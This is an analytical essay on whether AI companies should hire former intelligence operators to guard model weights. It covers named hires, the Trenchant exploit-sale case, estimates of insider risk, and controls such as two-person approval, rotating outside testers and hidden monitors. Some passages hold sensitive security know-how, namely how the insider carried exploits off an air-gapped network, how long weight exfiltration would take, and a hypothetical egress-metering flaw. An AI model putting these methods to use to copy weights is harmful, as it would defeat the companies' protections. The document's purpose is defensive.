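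Rivals are getting the same tools. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, and an attempt with one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19. If that gap holds, states with few skilled hackers could have something like GPT-6 Astra's abilities by mid-2027. A state that steals a leading model's weights gets such abilities sooner and can use the stolen model to attack the company again.

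Once AI can hack, more attackers will be able to find zero-days, and a company will need better engineering and faster repairs to defend against all of them. It will need former operators mainly to defend against the few attackers who can also stay hidden and exploit people. An AI company can largely get exploit-writing skill from its own models, so a candidate who mostly wrote exploits for a state is much easier to replace than one who ran long operations and had to decide when to wait and when to give up.

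## How people hired from intelligence agencies have behaved in private work

An AI company that wants to hire someone who has run long operations for a state has to recruit former members of intelligence agencies or the armed forces. OpenAI and Anthropic already recruit former officials, but most of those they have named led organisations, and hardly any are publicly known to have done hacking themselves.

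### Whom the companies have named

OpenAI's board has included someone who had worked in intelligence for most of the time since 2021. *网络人才迁移* (慢, 2026), a Chinese-language book about Americans who leave government cyber work for companies, says that Will Hurd, a CIA officer for nine years, joined the board in 2021 and left in 2023 to run for president. Paul Nakasone joined in June 2024, about four months after leaving the NSA. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on the company's most important safety and security decisions. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee consults outside experts including Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, who already advised the company on security.

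Aristedes Mahairas, who runs OpenAI's corporate security, comes from law enforcement. He spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and joined OpenAI in August 2025, Constantin reports. Anthropic's best-known people from government sit on a national security advisory council that the company set up the same year.

| Person | Role at the company | Earlier public work | Known link to offensive hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
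| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI, board member | Head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | Commanded people who did it |
| Rob Joyce | OpenAI, outside adviser | Head of the NSA's hacking unit, later its cybersecurity director | Ran the unit |
| John Carlin | OpenAI, outside adviser | Cybersecurity official | None described |
| Aristedes Mahairas | OpenAI, head of corporate security | FBI | None described |
| Dan Driscoll | OpenAI, senior counselor | Secretary of the Army | None described |
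| Will Hurd | OpenAI, board member until 2023 | CIA officer, politician | None described |
| David Cohen | Anthropic, advisory council | Twice deputy director of the CIA | None described |
| Dave Luber | Anthropic, advisory council | Cybersecurity director of the NSA | None described |
| Patrick Shanahan | Anthropic, advisory council | Acting Secretary of Defense | None described |
| Roy Blunt | Anthropic, advisory council | US senator | None described |

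Two of these ten people led state hackers, but none is described as having personally broken into networks. Joyce comes closest, but is an adviser whose other listed clients include Microsoft and the accounting firm PwC.

The table leaves out policy staff, and OpenAI has hired many of them. According to 慢, the company hired more than a dozen people from government between early 2024 and mid-2025. One of them, Katrina Mulligan, had worked on the White House's response to Edward Snowden's leaks and now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships.

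A count of named people probably misses some former operators. Companies announce new board members but rarely announce engineers, and someone who hacked for a state may not be allowed to list that work on a CV. OpenAI has also hired people from the CIA without naming them, and they could be analysts, people who recruited spies, or hackers.

Still, neither company appears to have followed Harris and Harris's recommendation to put operators in charge. Critics who worry about former hackers' loyalties may also be focusing on the wrong people, because a former agency director has more friends in government than a former hacker and more influence over the company's decisions, though probably less chance to copy a file.

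### What the new security staff do

Below board level, the companies are mainly hiring people to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks job data. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

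Revelio counted people by the jobs they were hired to do, so its figures don't show how many came from intelligence agencies, though some surely did. Constantin says Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply.

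The job adverts are more informative than the totals. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes three of them:

| Job | Main tasks | Experience required | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior global security investigator, OpenAI | Run investigations that last months; check suppliers, hardware and software | At least eight years of investigative or security work, and a US security clearance | $230,400 to $500,000 |
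| Threat intelligence engineer, Anthropic | Track groups that attack AI companies; write rules that detect them | At least five years, with deep knowledge of a particular state-backed or criminal group | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Insider risk investigator, Anthropic | Follow up alerts about staff; hold "sensitive interviews" | Skill with software that logs activity and flags odd behaviour | Not given |

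None of the three jobs requires offensive experience. A former operator might do well in the second, but so might an analyst who had spent years following one Russian group at a security company. RAND's SL3 benchmark likewise counts experience with state-backed groups whether it comes from offence or defence.

OpenAI has also raised its standards. In early 2024 it wanted an insider risk investigator with three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. The change fits the publicly known attacks on AI companies, in which investigators would have been useful more often than hackers.

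People in these jobs have considerable power over their colleagues. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. 虎嗅网 relays that the security team looked at their personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three denied leaking. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Because the messages had disappeared, outsiders can't tell who is right. The account does not link the inquiry to anyone's intelligence background, but a company that hires professional spy-catchers should expect more inquiries like it, and some will accuse innocent people.

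The companies can use outside testers such as SpecterOps for hands-on attack work, and those testers need not be intelligence veterans either. Four former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, founded the security firm Cathedral, which took part in an Anthropic programme for finding flaws. Cathedral targeted the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. In less than 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that only "limited" systems were involved and that the agent had not reached weights or code.

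### What the companies gain besides skill

Some of these appointments may have little to do with protecting weights. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) argues that AI companies are poaching former agency chiefs to win public contracts and reassure the administration while their share prices look vulnerable. OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll in November 2026 to advise on how AI can strengthen national security and to work with American allies, a role closer to diplomacy than to securing servers.

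If that is the purpose, the company is paying partly for the person's ties to government, so it can hardly treat those ties as disqualifying. It can still keep the person away from the weights, since a board member or an ambassador to the Pentagon does not need to log in to the servers that hold them.

A security clearance also ties an employee to the government, which can revoke it. OpenAI's advert for an investigator requires one. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, and ordered agencies to suspend clearances at organisations linked to him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned about a week later, reportedly to protect his colleagues' clearances.

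An investigator at an AI company could face similar pressure even without any loyalty to a former agency. Suppose an official asks about an unreleased model and mentions that the investigator's clearance is due for renewal. Without the clearance, the investigator could lose the job. A company could reduce this risk by requiring clearances only for work that involves classified information.

### The executive who sold his company's exploits

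People who distrust former intelligence staff worry most about the case of Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, now called the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He later rose to run Trenchant, an American-owned company that finds software flaws and builds exploits for the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to a Russian broker.

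Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* gives the fullest account, based largely on court documents. In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys and resells exploits. He agreed to sell the first exploit for $240,000 in cryptocurrency, with more to come once the firm had checked that it worked. The contracts also paid him for support after the sale, such as supplying a version that got around a fix if the maker of the targeted software fixed the flaw.

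Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. This kept out remote intruders, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data, activity and logs on the network. He copied the files onto a portable device and carried them out.

In October 2024, about 30 months after the sales began, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. Williams had just become general manager and oversaw the company's inquiry. A few months later, he told a Trenchant developer by video call that the company suspected the developer of working for another firm. Trenchant later dismissed the developer, who learned only from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome browser exploits. He said he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome.

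Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he agreed to supply an eighth item for $500,000. He sent it days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. When they asked how someone might have taken the code, he described copying it to a phone or an external drive, the method he had used. At a second interview in August, the agents showed him his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The department said the judge also ordered him to pay $1.3 million in restitution, but Zero Day later reported that the court had not yet settled the amount. CyberScoop reported that the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker.

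### What the Williams case shows about loyalty

Williams seems to have acted for money. His contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received about $1.3 million. In a letter to the court, he blamed depression, burnout and financial trouble. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period and that any money trouble came from his taste for luxury. Both accounts could be true, and neither involves an attachment to Russia or secret orders from Australia.

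Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen the tools he thought least harmful, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew they would go to the Russian government. This is a weak defence of his judgement. Operation Zero openly claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Williams also kept selling after he found that a broker in South Korea was offering some of the same code.

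He sold to a broker that supplies Russia despite having a background that would have reassured most employers. He had served in Australia's air force reserves, his wife had worked in the same part of the agency, and he told the court that most of his friends since 2007 came from intelligence or cybersecurity.

It is also unclear whether Williams counts as a former operator. In 2008 and 2009 he worked in a section of the agency that looked for hidden flaws in products such as firewalls and encryption devices before Australia's classified networks used them. His team had some of an attacker's skills, and the agency may have passed the flaws they found to its own hackers. But there is no public evidence that Williams broke into networks for Australia. His case is better evidence about people with too much access to valuable secrets than about people who have hacked for a state.

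Stronger vetting is the usual remedy, and Uren expects governments to demand it from companies like Trenchant. Uren argues against shutting such companies out of the business, because agencies have different needs and can't do all the work themselves. The NSA wants exploits it can use covertly for a long time, whereas the FBI may have to explain its methods in court, so the two don't share tools easily. Many smaller agencies lack the staff to build their own tools.

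Vetting might not have caught Williams, though. The chief security officer of Verkada, a company that sells security equipment, recommends that firms with a role in national security check applicants' finances and social lives, use lie detectors where necessary, and regularly review employees' finances. Prosecutors say Williams spent about $1.3 million on holidays, cars, jewellery and a deposit on a house. Much of that spending would have looked extravagant rather than suspicious for someone whose salary reached more than $775,000 in 2024.

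The theft depended much more on Williams's access and rank than on his past. Regardless of his finances, it would have been harder if the company had prevented anyone from copying the exploits alone, or if someone who didn't answer to him had run the inquiry. 虎嗅网 quotes a security recruiter as saying that security teams have no veto and executives do as they like. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should give other people a way to step in when the boss won't listen. He was talking about executives whom spies try to charm, but the advice applies equally to an executive who is the thief.

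An AI company has one advantage over Trenchant, since model weights are much larger than exploits. This advantage is smaller against a thief inside the building. A 4-bit copy of a 1,000 GB model takes up 250 GB, which fits on many phones, and limits on data leaving over the network don't stop someone from copying it to a phone plugged into a machine with access to the weights.

The small size of the payment is also worrying. Williams received $1.3 million for supplying all eight items, though he estimated that two of them alone were worth about $35 million to Trenchant. A state that wanted a model worth billions might need to offer an insider only a tiny fraction of the model's value.

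### Companies that intelligence veterans founded

Trenchant's history includes ordinary work as well as the scandal. It began as two Australian companies, Linchpin Labs and Azimuth Security. Former Australian intelligence officers and specialists from Five Eyes agencies started Linchpin in 2007. Mark Dowd, whom RAND quotes on attack surfaces, and another researcher, John McDonald, founded Azimuth in 2008. In 2016 Azimuth built a tool that the FBI used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. L3Harris, an American defence contractor, bought both companies in 2018 and merged them.

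Linchpin's founders used their old contacts to sell to their former employers. The firm kept ties to several agencies, and nobody had to hide them because those agencies were its customers. Critics of former operators would fear such ties, but the firm's known betrayal was by an executive who joined in 2016, and it harmed both the agencies and the company.

This evidence applies only partly to an AI company. A supplier can sell exploits to the NSA as ordinary business, but an Anthropic employee who gave the agency a copy of the weights would be stealing them. Linchpin's employees rarely had to choose between the company and their old agency, so their record is weak evidence of how they would have chosen.

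IronNet is a more cautionary example, though not about loyalty. Keith Alexander founded the security company in 2014, soon after retiring as director of the NSA. It reportedly raised more than $300 million, went public in 2021 at a value of about $3 billion, and ran out of money and closed in 2023. Former employees told Bloomberg that Alexander's reputation had won the customers and that managers had been unwilling to invest in the technology. Many start-ups fail, and former employees of a bankrupt company tend to be bitter. But a company that hires a famous spy chief should still check what the person can do now, much as it would test a hacker.

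Most intelligence staff who move into private work never start a company or appear in a newspaper. Among those who left during the government's cuts of 2025 and stayed in the field, most probably went to established security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, or to traditional defence contractors. These companies sell protection to thousands of customers, many of them foreign. If former intelligence staff often sabotaged their customers' defences, some customers would probably have caught them, and rival companies would have been glad to publicise it.

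But this uneventful record is better evidence that former intelligence staff won't wreck or openly steal things than that they can be trusted with secrets their old agency wants. An analyst at a security company could tell an old agency about a customer's network without damaging anything, and the customer might never find out.

### Working secretly for the old agency

The best-known betrayals by people with intelligence backgrounds harmed the agencies they had worked for. Williams sold tools meant for his old agency and its allies to a broker that supplies their adversary. Joshua Schulte stole CIA tools he had helped build, and Snowden exposed the NSA's secrets. None of the three was secretly working for an old agency inside a company, which is the main fear about former state hackers.

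Zero Day adds that people who develop hacking tools for NATO governments have sold to outside buyers before. Usually they were independent researchers selling their own work, often to countries friendly to the West, such as Israel or the United Arab Emirates. These sales were also motivated by money. Williams shocked the industry because he was a senior executive who stole from his own employer and sold to Russia.

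The public would be unlikely to hear about a former intelligence employee who secretly kept working for their old agency, so the public record is weak evidence that this is rare. Trenchant learned of its losses because the FBI noticed the tools in foreign hands and warned the company. If an employee had been passing files to an American agency, the FBI would have had much less reason to investigate, and the agency could have asked the FBI to drop any investigation. Prosecutors might also decline to bring a case that would reveal a secret operation in open court.

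A company that found an employee was reporting to an agency might stay quiet too and simply dismiss the person, particularly if it had contracts with the same government. The employee would probably not talk either, for fear of breaking a duty of secrecy. So a betrayal for money or for a foreign buyer is much more likely to reach court than one for the home government, even if both are equally common.

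It seems reasonable to think that secret tasking of this sort is uncommon. An operation inside a large company would involve several people over several years, and any of them might tell a journalist or a member of Congress about it, as Snowden did with much better-guarded programmes. American agencies can also get a lot from AI companies by asking. The lack of a prosecution is very weak evidence that such tasking is uncommon.

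### How often former intelligence staff betray an employer

Scandals are a bad guide to risk because the rate of betrayal also depends on how many former intelligence staff had a chance to betray someone and didn't. That number must be large. According to 慢, the NSA cut about 2,000 jobs in 2025 and the CIA planned to cut 1,200, and people leave both agencies every year anyway.

Even if we knew how many former intelligence employees work in private security, any estimate of how often they steal from employers would depend heavily on how many thieves go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 of them and that courts convict five over ten years for betraying an employer. That is one conviction a year for every 20,000 people. The table shows what this rate would mean for a company with 50 such employees.

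| Share of betrayals that end in a conviction | Yearly risk per person | One betrayal expected at the company every |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 20,000 | 400 years |
| One in ten | 1 in 2,000 | 40 years |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 200 | 4 years |

The number of convictions is the same in every row, but the risk ranges from negligible to alarming. A rate from the wider security industry would probably be too low for an AI company, because a foreign intelligence service will put more effort into targeting its staff than most other targets.

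A company also needs to know whether former intelligence staff are riskier than its other candidates. Published accounts of suspected insiders at Google, Twitter and OpenAI don't describe any of them as former intelligence staff. But ordinary employees far outnumber former intelligence staff, so these cases don't show that an ordinary employee is the greater risk. If former intelligence staff make up 1 percent of a workforce and are ten times as likely as their colleagues to steal, they will account for only about 9 percent of the thieves. Three cases picked at random would include none of them about three times out of four.

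The known cases don't show whether former intelligence staff are safer than other employees, equally safe or much more dangerous. Neither a list of famous traitors nor the thousands of former staff who did nothing wrong can settle the question.

The company can use these cases in planning because they show how thefts happen. Williams had broad access that nobody else controlled, and authority over the people looking for the thief. Schulte worked on a network where nobody monitored users. A researcher or an accountant with the same freedom could have done as much harm without having worked for a spy agency.

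## Ways to use attack expertise without depending on loyalty

A company can limit the harm any one former operator could do, even though it can't reliably tell which of them would betray it. It can keep them away from the weights, check their work, and bring in outside testers or government advisers. None of these arrangements addresses every kind of conflicting loyalty.

| Arrangement | Helps most against | Helps least against | Main cost |
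|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and testing without access to weights | Secret tasking; selling to the highest bidder | Duties of secrecy | Advisers miss problems they can't see |
| Two people for each sensitive act | Secret tasking; selling | Duties of secrecy | Delay |
| Several readers for each finding | Old friendships; secret tasking | Selling | More people know each flaw |
| Disclosure of ties | Duties of secrecy; reserve service | Secret tasking | Good applicants may stay away |
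| Repeated vetting | Selling | Old friendships | Money and privacy |
| Changing outside testers, from several countries | Duties of secrecy; secret tasking | Selling | More outsiders learn the defences |
| Advice from a government agency | Hidden ties of any kind | The agency's own interests | The agency may leave out flaws it uses |

### Advice without access

Former operators can review designs, plan attacks and test defences without standing access to the weights (an account that works at any time without fresh approval). At SL3, RAND would give nobody standing access. It would let at most 100 people run their own programs on a server that limits output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. A former operator who reviews the design of that server does not need to be in any of these groups.

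This leaves a disloyal adviser with little to steal except knowledge of the defences, and the company can limit that too. For SL4, RAND recommends several monitoring systems that most employees can't see or read about. If the company hides some of them from its testers as well, a disloyal tester can't tell anyone how to avoid them, and the company also learns from the exercise whether they work.

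But the adviser may miss a weakness in a part of the system they can't see, and an engineer has to carry out the advice. If secrecy prevents the adviser from explaining the advice, the engineer may fix the wrong thing. The company can reduce this risk by letting the adviser check the finished repair on a copy of the system that holds fake weights.

### A second person who isn't a friend

If two people must approve each sensitive action, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires one of the two to hold the highest internal clearance when the action involves weights. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The draft also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

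Suppose 20 people can approve copies of the model weights, and two of them are working together to steal the weights. If the one who requests a copy can choose who approves it, the pair will succeed every time. If the company picks the approver at random from the other 19 people, the pair will succeed about 5 percent of the time.

Choosing approvers at random doesn't help much if most of them once worked for the same agency and trust each other's requests. The person who approves a former operator's request should therefore come from outside that agency and understand the work well enough to refuse a bad request. Such people are scarce, and waiting for one can slow an urgent repair. A company could let one person shut a system down in an emergency but still require two to restart it.

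### How many people should read a finding

Someone who finds a flaw can keep it secret, and a manager who receives the report can suppress it. Peter Williams, who sold his company's exploits, oversaw the company's inquiry into the thefts. Sending each finding to several people makes it harder for any one of them to hide it, but gives more people the chance to leak it.

Suppose each reader of a finding has a 1 percent chance of leaking it and a 1 percent chance of wanting to bury it, independently of the other readers. With three readers, the chance of a leak rises to about 3 percent, but the chance that all three want to bury the finding is one in a million. With 20 readers, the chance of a leak is 18 percent, and there is almost no further protection against the finding being buried. Real readers aren't independent, since they may share a boss or a former employer, so a company should choose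 a few readers who have neither in common.

The same rule should apply to the board. If an employee is reported for passing secrets to the NSA, the report should go to members with no ties to the agency. At OpenAI, that would exclude Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who sits on the Safety and Security Committee, though there is no evidence that he has misused the position.

At SL4, RAND also wants employees to know how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. Reporting to the FBI would help against an executive who sells secrets abroad, but much less if the executive had arranged the access for an American agency. Staff therefore need another route, such as an outside lawyer or an independent director.

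### Declaring ties and checking them again

The company could keep a register of where each former operator served, which duties of secrecy still apply, and any reserve unit they belong to. Operators may not be able to describe the secrets, but the company can still avoid assigning them work where those duties are likely to matter. It can also keep reservists whose units attack networks away from findings those units could use.

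In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, staff with more access have more obligations. From the third of five levels, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they also face restrictions after they leave the job.

A rule that staff report foreign contacts would miss the main worry about an American who once worked for the NSA, because dinner with a former colleague in Maryland isn't a foreign contact. A company that wants its rule to cover every government has to state that explicitly, for example by requiring staff to report any conversation in which an official of any country asks about weights, unreleased models or security. Asking staff about every friendship would be far more intrusive and would probably tell the company very little.

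Federal law has a similar gap. The statute 50 U.S.C. 3073a makes an openly mercenary career harder by limiting the work that former intelligence staff may do for foreign governments, but it doesn't address loyalty to an American agency. An AI company has to cover that in its own contracts.

People's circumstances also change after they are hired. RAND recommends screening every six months at SL3, including for staff with access to other sensitive systems, so it would cover many testers who never handle the weights. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose longer gaps, from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 at the highest, but combine them with continuous monitoring. If someone runs into debt at a random moment, the next screening is on average three months away under RAND's schedule and six and a half months away under the draft's schedule for the highest level.

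Screening is better at finding debts than divided loyalties. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes that government agencies design the screening for AI staff with sensitive access, which may require changes to employment law. It cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Government help might catch more foreign agents, but it would also give the government influence over who protects the weights from the government itself.

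### What banks require of their testers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms selected by regulators to hold a threat-led test at least every three years, in which skilled attackers target the live systems that support the firm's critical work. The largest banks, which the law calls significant, may use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if a regulator approves, but must hire outsiders for every third test. A firm on the minimum schedule could therefore go nine years between outside tests, which would be far too long for an AI company.

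The testers must hold certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets more detailed rules. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and five references. A separate provider gathers intelligence on likely attackers. If one company supplies both services, the intelligence staff may not report to the testers. They also may not do defensive work for the bank at the same time.

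The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report every week to the regulator and to the small team running the exercise inside the bank. Afterwards, the testers must remove any backdoors and securely delete the passwords they captured. The bank must then write a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

Much of this would suit an AI company. It could give testers accounts that expire after 12 weeks, require proof that they have removed their tools, and forbid them from testing defences they helped to build. It would have to change the rule about live systems, because RAND bars third parties from the weights at SL4. The testers could instead attack the real interface software on a separate server that holds fake weights.

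The insurance is less useful because a payment can make up for money a bank loses but can't bring back a stolen model. The requirement may still help, since an insurer has its own reasons to look into a testing firm's record.

DORA also does little about national loyalties. Its rules on conflicts of interest mainly concern a tester's other work for the bank or its suppliers, and Articles 26 and 27 don't require a bank to change its outside testers. A regulator can block a tester who doesn't meet the rules, including requirements from national security law. But that protects the interests of the regulator's own country, which may be the country an AI company is worried about.

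An AI company could go further by hiring teams from different countries in turn. Japanese and American teams, for example, are unlikely to hide flaws for each other's intelligence agencies, so each might report a flaw that the other had hidden. Alternating between American and British teams would give less protection than it seems to, because their intelligence agencies work closely together. A tester from China would have a more serious conflict of interest, since China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

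Each new team also learns how the defences work and keeps that knowledge when it leaves. Two teams that overlap on the most important parts of the system are probably better than six that each see all of it. There may be few firms good enough for the hardest tests. The European Commission allows for such shortages by letting a bank, in exceptional cases, hire a team that falls short of some requirements if the bank reduces the added risk and records how.

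The worst part of the European model to copy would be who receives the test reports. A bank can usually tell its regulator about a flaw without worrying that the regulator will exploit it. If the NSA had the regulator's role for AI companies, testers would be sending weekly reports on weaknesses to an agency that collects them. The European rules partly address this problem by letting the regulator ask for final reports that leave out information an attacker could readily use. Such reports should be the default for AI companies. The regulator would see proof that the company had fixed a flaw without learning how to exploit it.

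### Advice from a government

A government can share attack expertise without placing anyone inside a company. A US defence act enacted in December 2025 requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The agency must identify vulnerabilities, work with outside experts, and publish and update the guidance, some of which may be classified.

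A more detailed bill would give a similar job to the NSA's AI Security Center. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in June 2025. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version that November, FedScoop reported. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (AGORA, 2025) would require the center to write an "AI Security Playbook" with a part that companies can read and, if necessary, a classified annex. The center would also have to interview specialists, visit AI facilities, and report to Congress within 270 days.

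The playbook would also have to identify which levels of security would need substantial government involvement. It would describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government environment, including how to vet the staff. Under the bill, the request to identify those levels doesn't authorise any regulation or enforcement.

AGORA still listed the bill as proposed in January 2026. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected bills, listed one enacted law, on a different subject. The bill may matter less now that the defence act covers some of the same issues. According to Lawfare, most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill.

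One advantage of this arrangement is that everyone knows whom the advisers work for. If the agency only gives advice and receives no information from the company, it learns nothing about the company's defences. The Cipher Brief proposes briefings of this kind, along with voluntary guidelines from CISA, the NSA and the FBI. It also proposes a centre where AI companies can share warnings with each other, which would make them less dependent on any one agency.

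The NSA attacks networks as well as defending them, so it has a reason to leave out flaws it wants to keep using. The bill defines theft as any unauthorised acquisition of advanced AI and focuses on theft by states and other well-resourced groups. Read literally, this could cover an American agency. The NSA seems very unlikely to include a full account of how to keep itself out, though Joyce's 2016 talk gave the basic measures.

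Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar conflict, because it advises companies on defence but is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. People who know how states attack can improve its advice, but a company can't tell what they have held back. For an American company worried about the NSA, British advice is only a partly independent check. CISA isn't an intelligence agency, so it has less of a conflict, but it probably also knows less about secret methods.

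The IFP essay goes much further, proposing that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and employees' login details. These exercises would test companies against current secret methods, which serving staff could use with their agency's permission but former operators often can't. The agencies would also learn how to reach the weights.

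A company could let an agency run such an exercise on fake weights, with the company's engineers recording every step. The company should insist on learning enough about each successful attack to stop it, because an agency that reports only that it got in will have learned more from the exercise than the company has.

### A flaw that the old agency would want

Suppose a former operator tests the interface through which researchers use a model. A commercial program counts the data leaving the server and cuts researchers off when they reach a limit. The tester discovers that if someone cancels a request at the right moment, the program sends the data without counting it. Anyone with a researcher's account could use this to copy the weights. Foreign ministries use the same program, so the tester's old agency would value the flaw even if it had no interest in AI.

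| | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The former operator, alone, with a permanent account | The former operator and a tester from another country, with accounts that expire |
| What they can reach | The real weights | Fake weights behind the same software |
| Who sees the raw record | The former operator, who writes the summary | An engineer, using logs the testers can't edit |
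| Who gets the finding | The head of security, a former colleague from the agency | The head of security, the interface's engineer and a director with no tie to the agency |
| What happens next | The head of security decides when to fix it | The company closes the interface that day and reopens it after a retest |

Under the weak arrangement, a tester who finds a flaw can tell the agency about it and not the company, so nobody else in the company knows it exists. Even if the tester reports the flaw to the company, the head of security could delay the repair as a favour to the agency, and an outsider would see only a slow repair.

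Under the strong arrangement, the other tester may notice the same behaviour, and the engineer can find it in the logs. The company can also have its own AI model search the program and send in a second team later. If the model and the second team each have a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 84 percent, or lower if they tend to miss the same things.

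An honest tester may face a harder problem if the agency already knew about the flaw and the tester recognises it from secret work. The duty of secrecy may then forbid the tester to report the flaw or even to explain the silence. The company can let testers drop any part of an exercise without giving a reason, then assign that part to someone else. But dropping a part would strongly hint that it contains a flaw. If the company also regularly swaps parts between testers at random, a change reveals much less, and someone not bound by the duty still examines the part.

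The strong arrangement can't stop the tester from telling the agency about the flaw, because it takes only two sentences to describe. Even a quick repair may come too late, since a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could take a compressed 100-gigabyte copy of the weights in under 14 minutes. The agency would need a researcher's account, but it might already have one. The company should therefore close the interface before repairing it.

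A second layer of defense would help more than repairing the program faster. RAND's hardware limit at SL4 would restrict the cable to about 50 gigabytes a year for a 1,000-gigabyte model, even if the faulty program miscounted. The thief would then need two years to take the compressed copy.

The company should also tell the program's maker about the flaw. Even after the company has protected its own weights, the agency could keep using the tester's knowledge of the flaw against foreign ministries until the maker releases a fix and customers install it.

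### Orders from the home state

All of these arrangements assume that the company can refuse a request. A government with legal power over the company may not have to persuade or recruit anyone. For example, the US defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. If a court upheld an order to hand over the weights, both approvers would have to obey it, whatever their loyalties. If the order also required secrecy, the people who normally receive findings might be unable to warn anyone.

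Technical protection doesn't fully solve this. A sealed chip that runs only approved programs can keep out a thief, but a government could order the company to approve a program that copies the weights. Requiring a second approval from staff in another country would make it harder for one government to force a copy, but it would also give a second government the power to block legitimate work. The first government could still seize the servers, punish staff at home, or forbid the company to share control with foreigners.

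These arrangements can still affect how a government gets the weights. If no single employee can quietly hand them over, an agency that wants them has to approach the company, whose lawyers can ask a judge to stop the agency.
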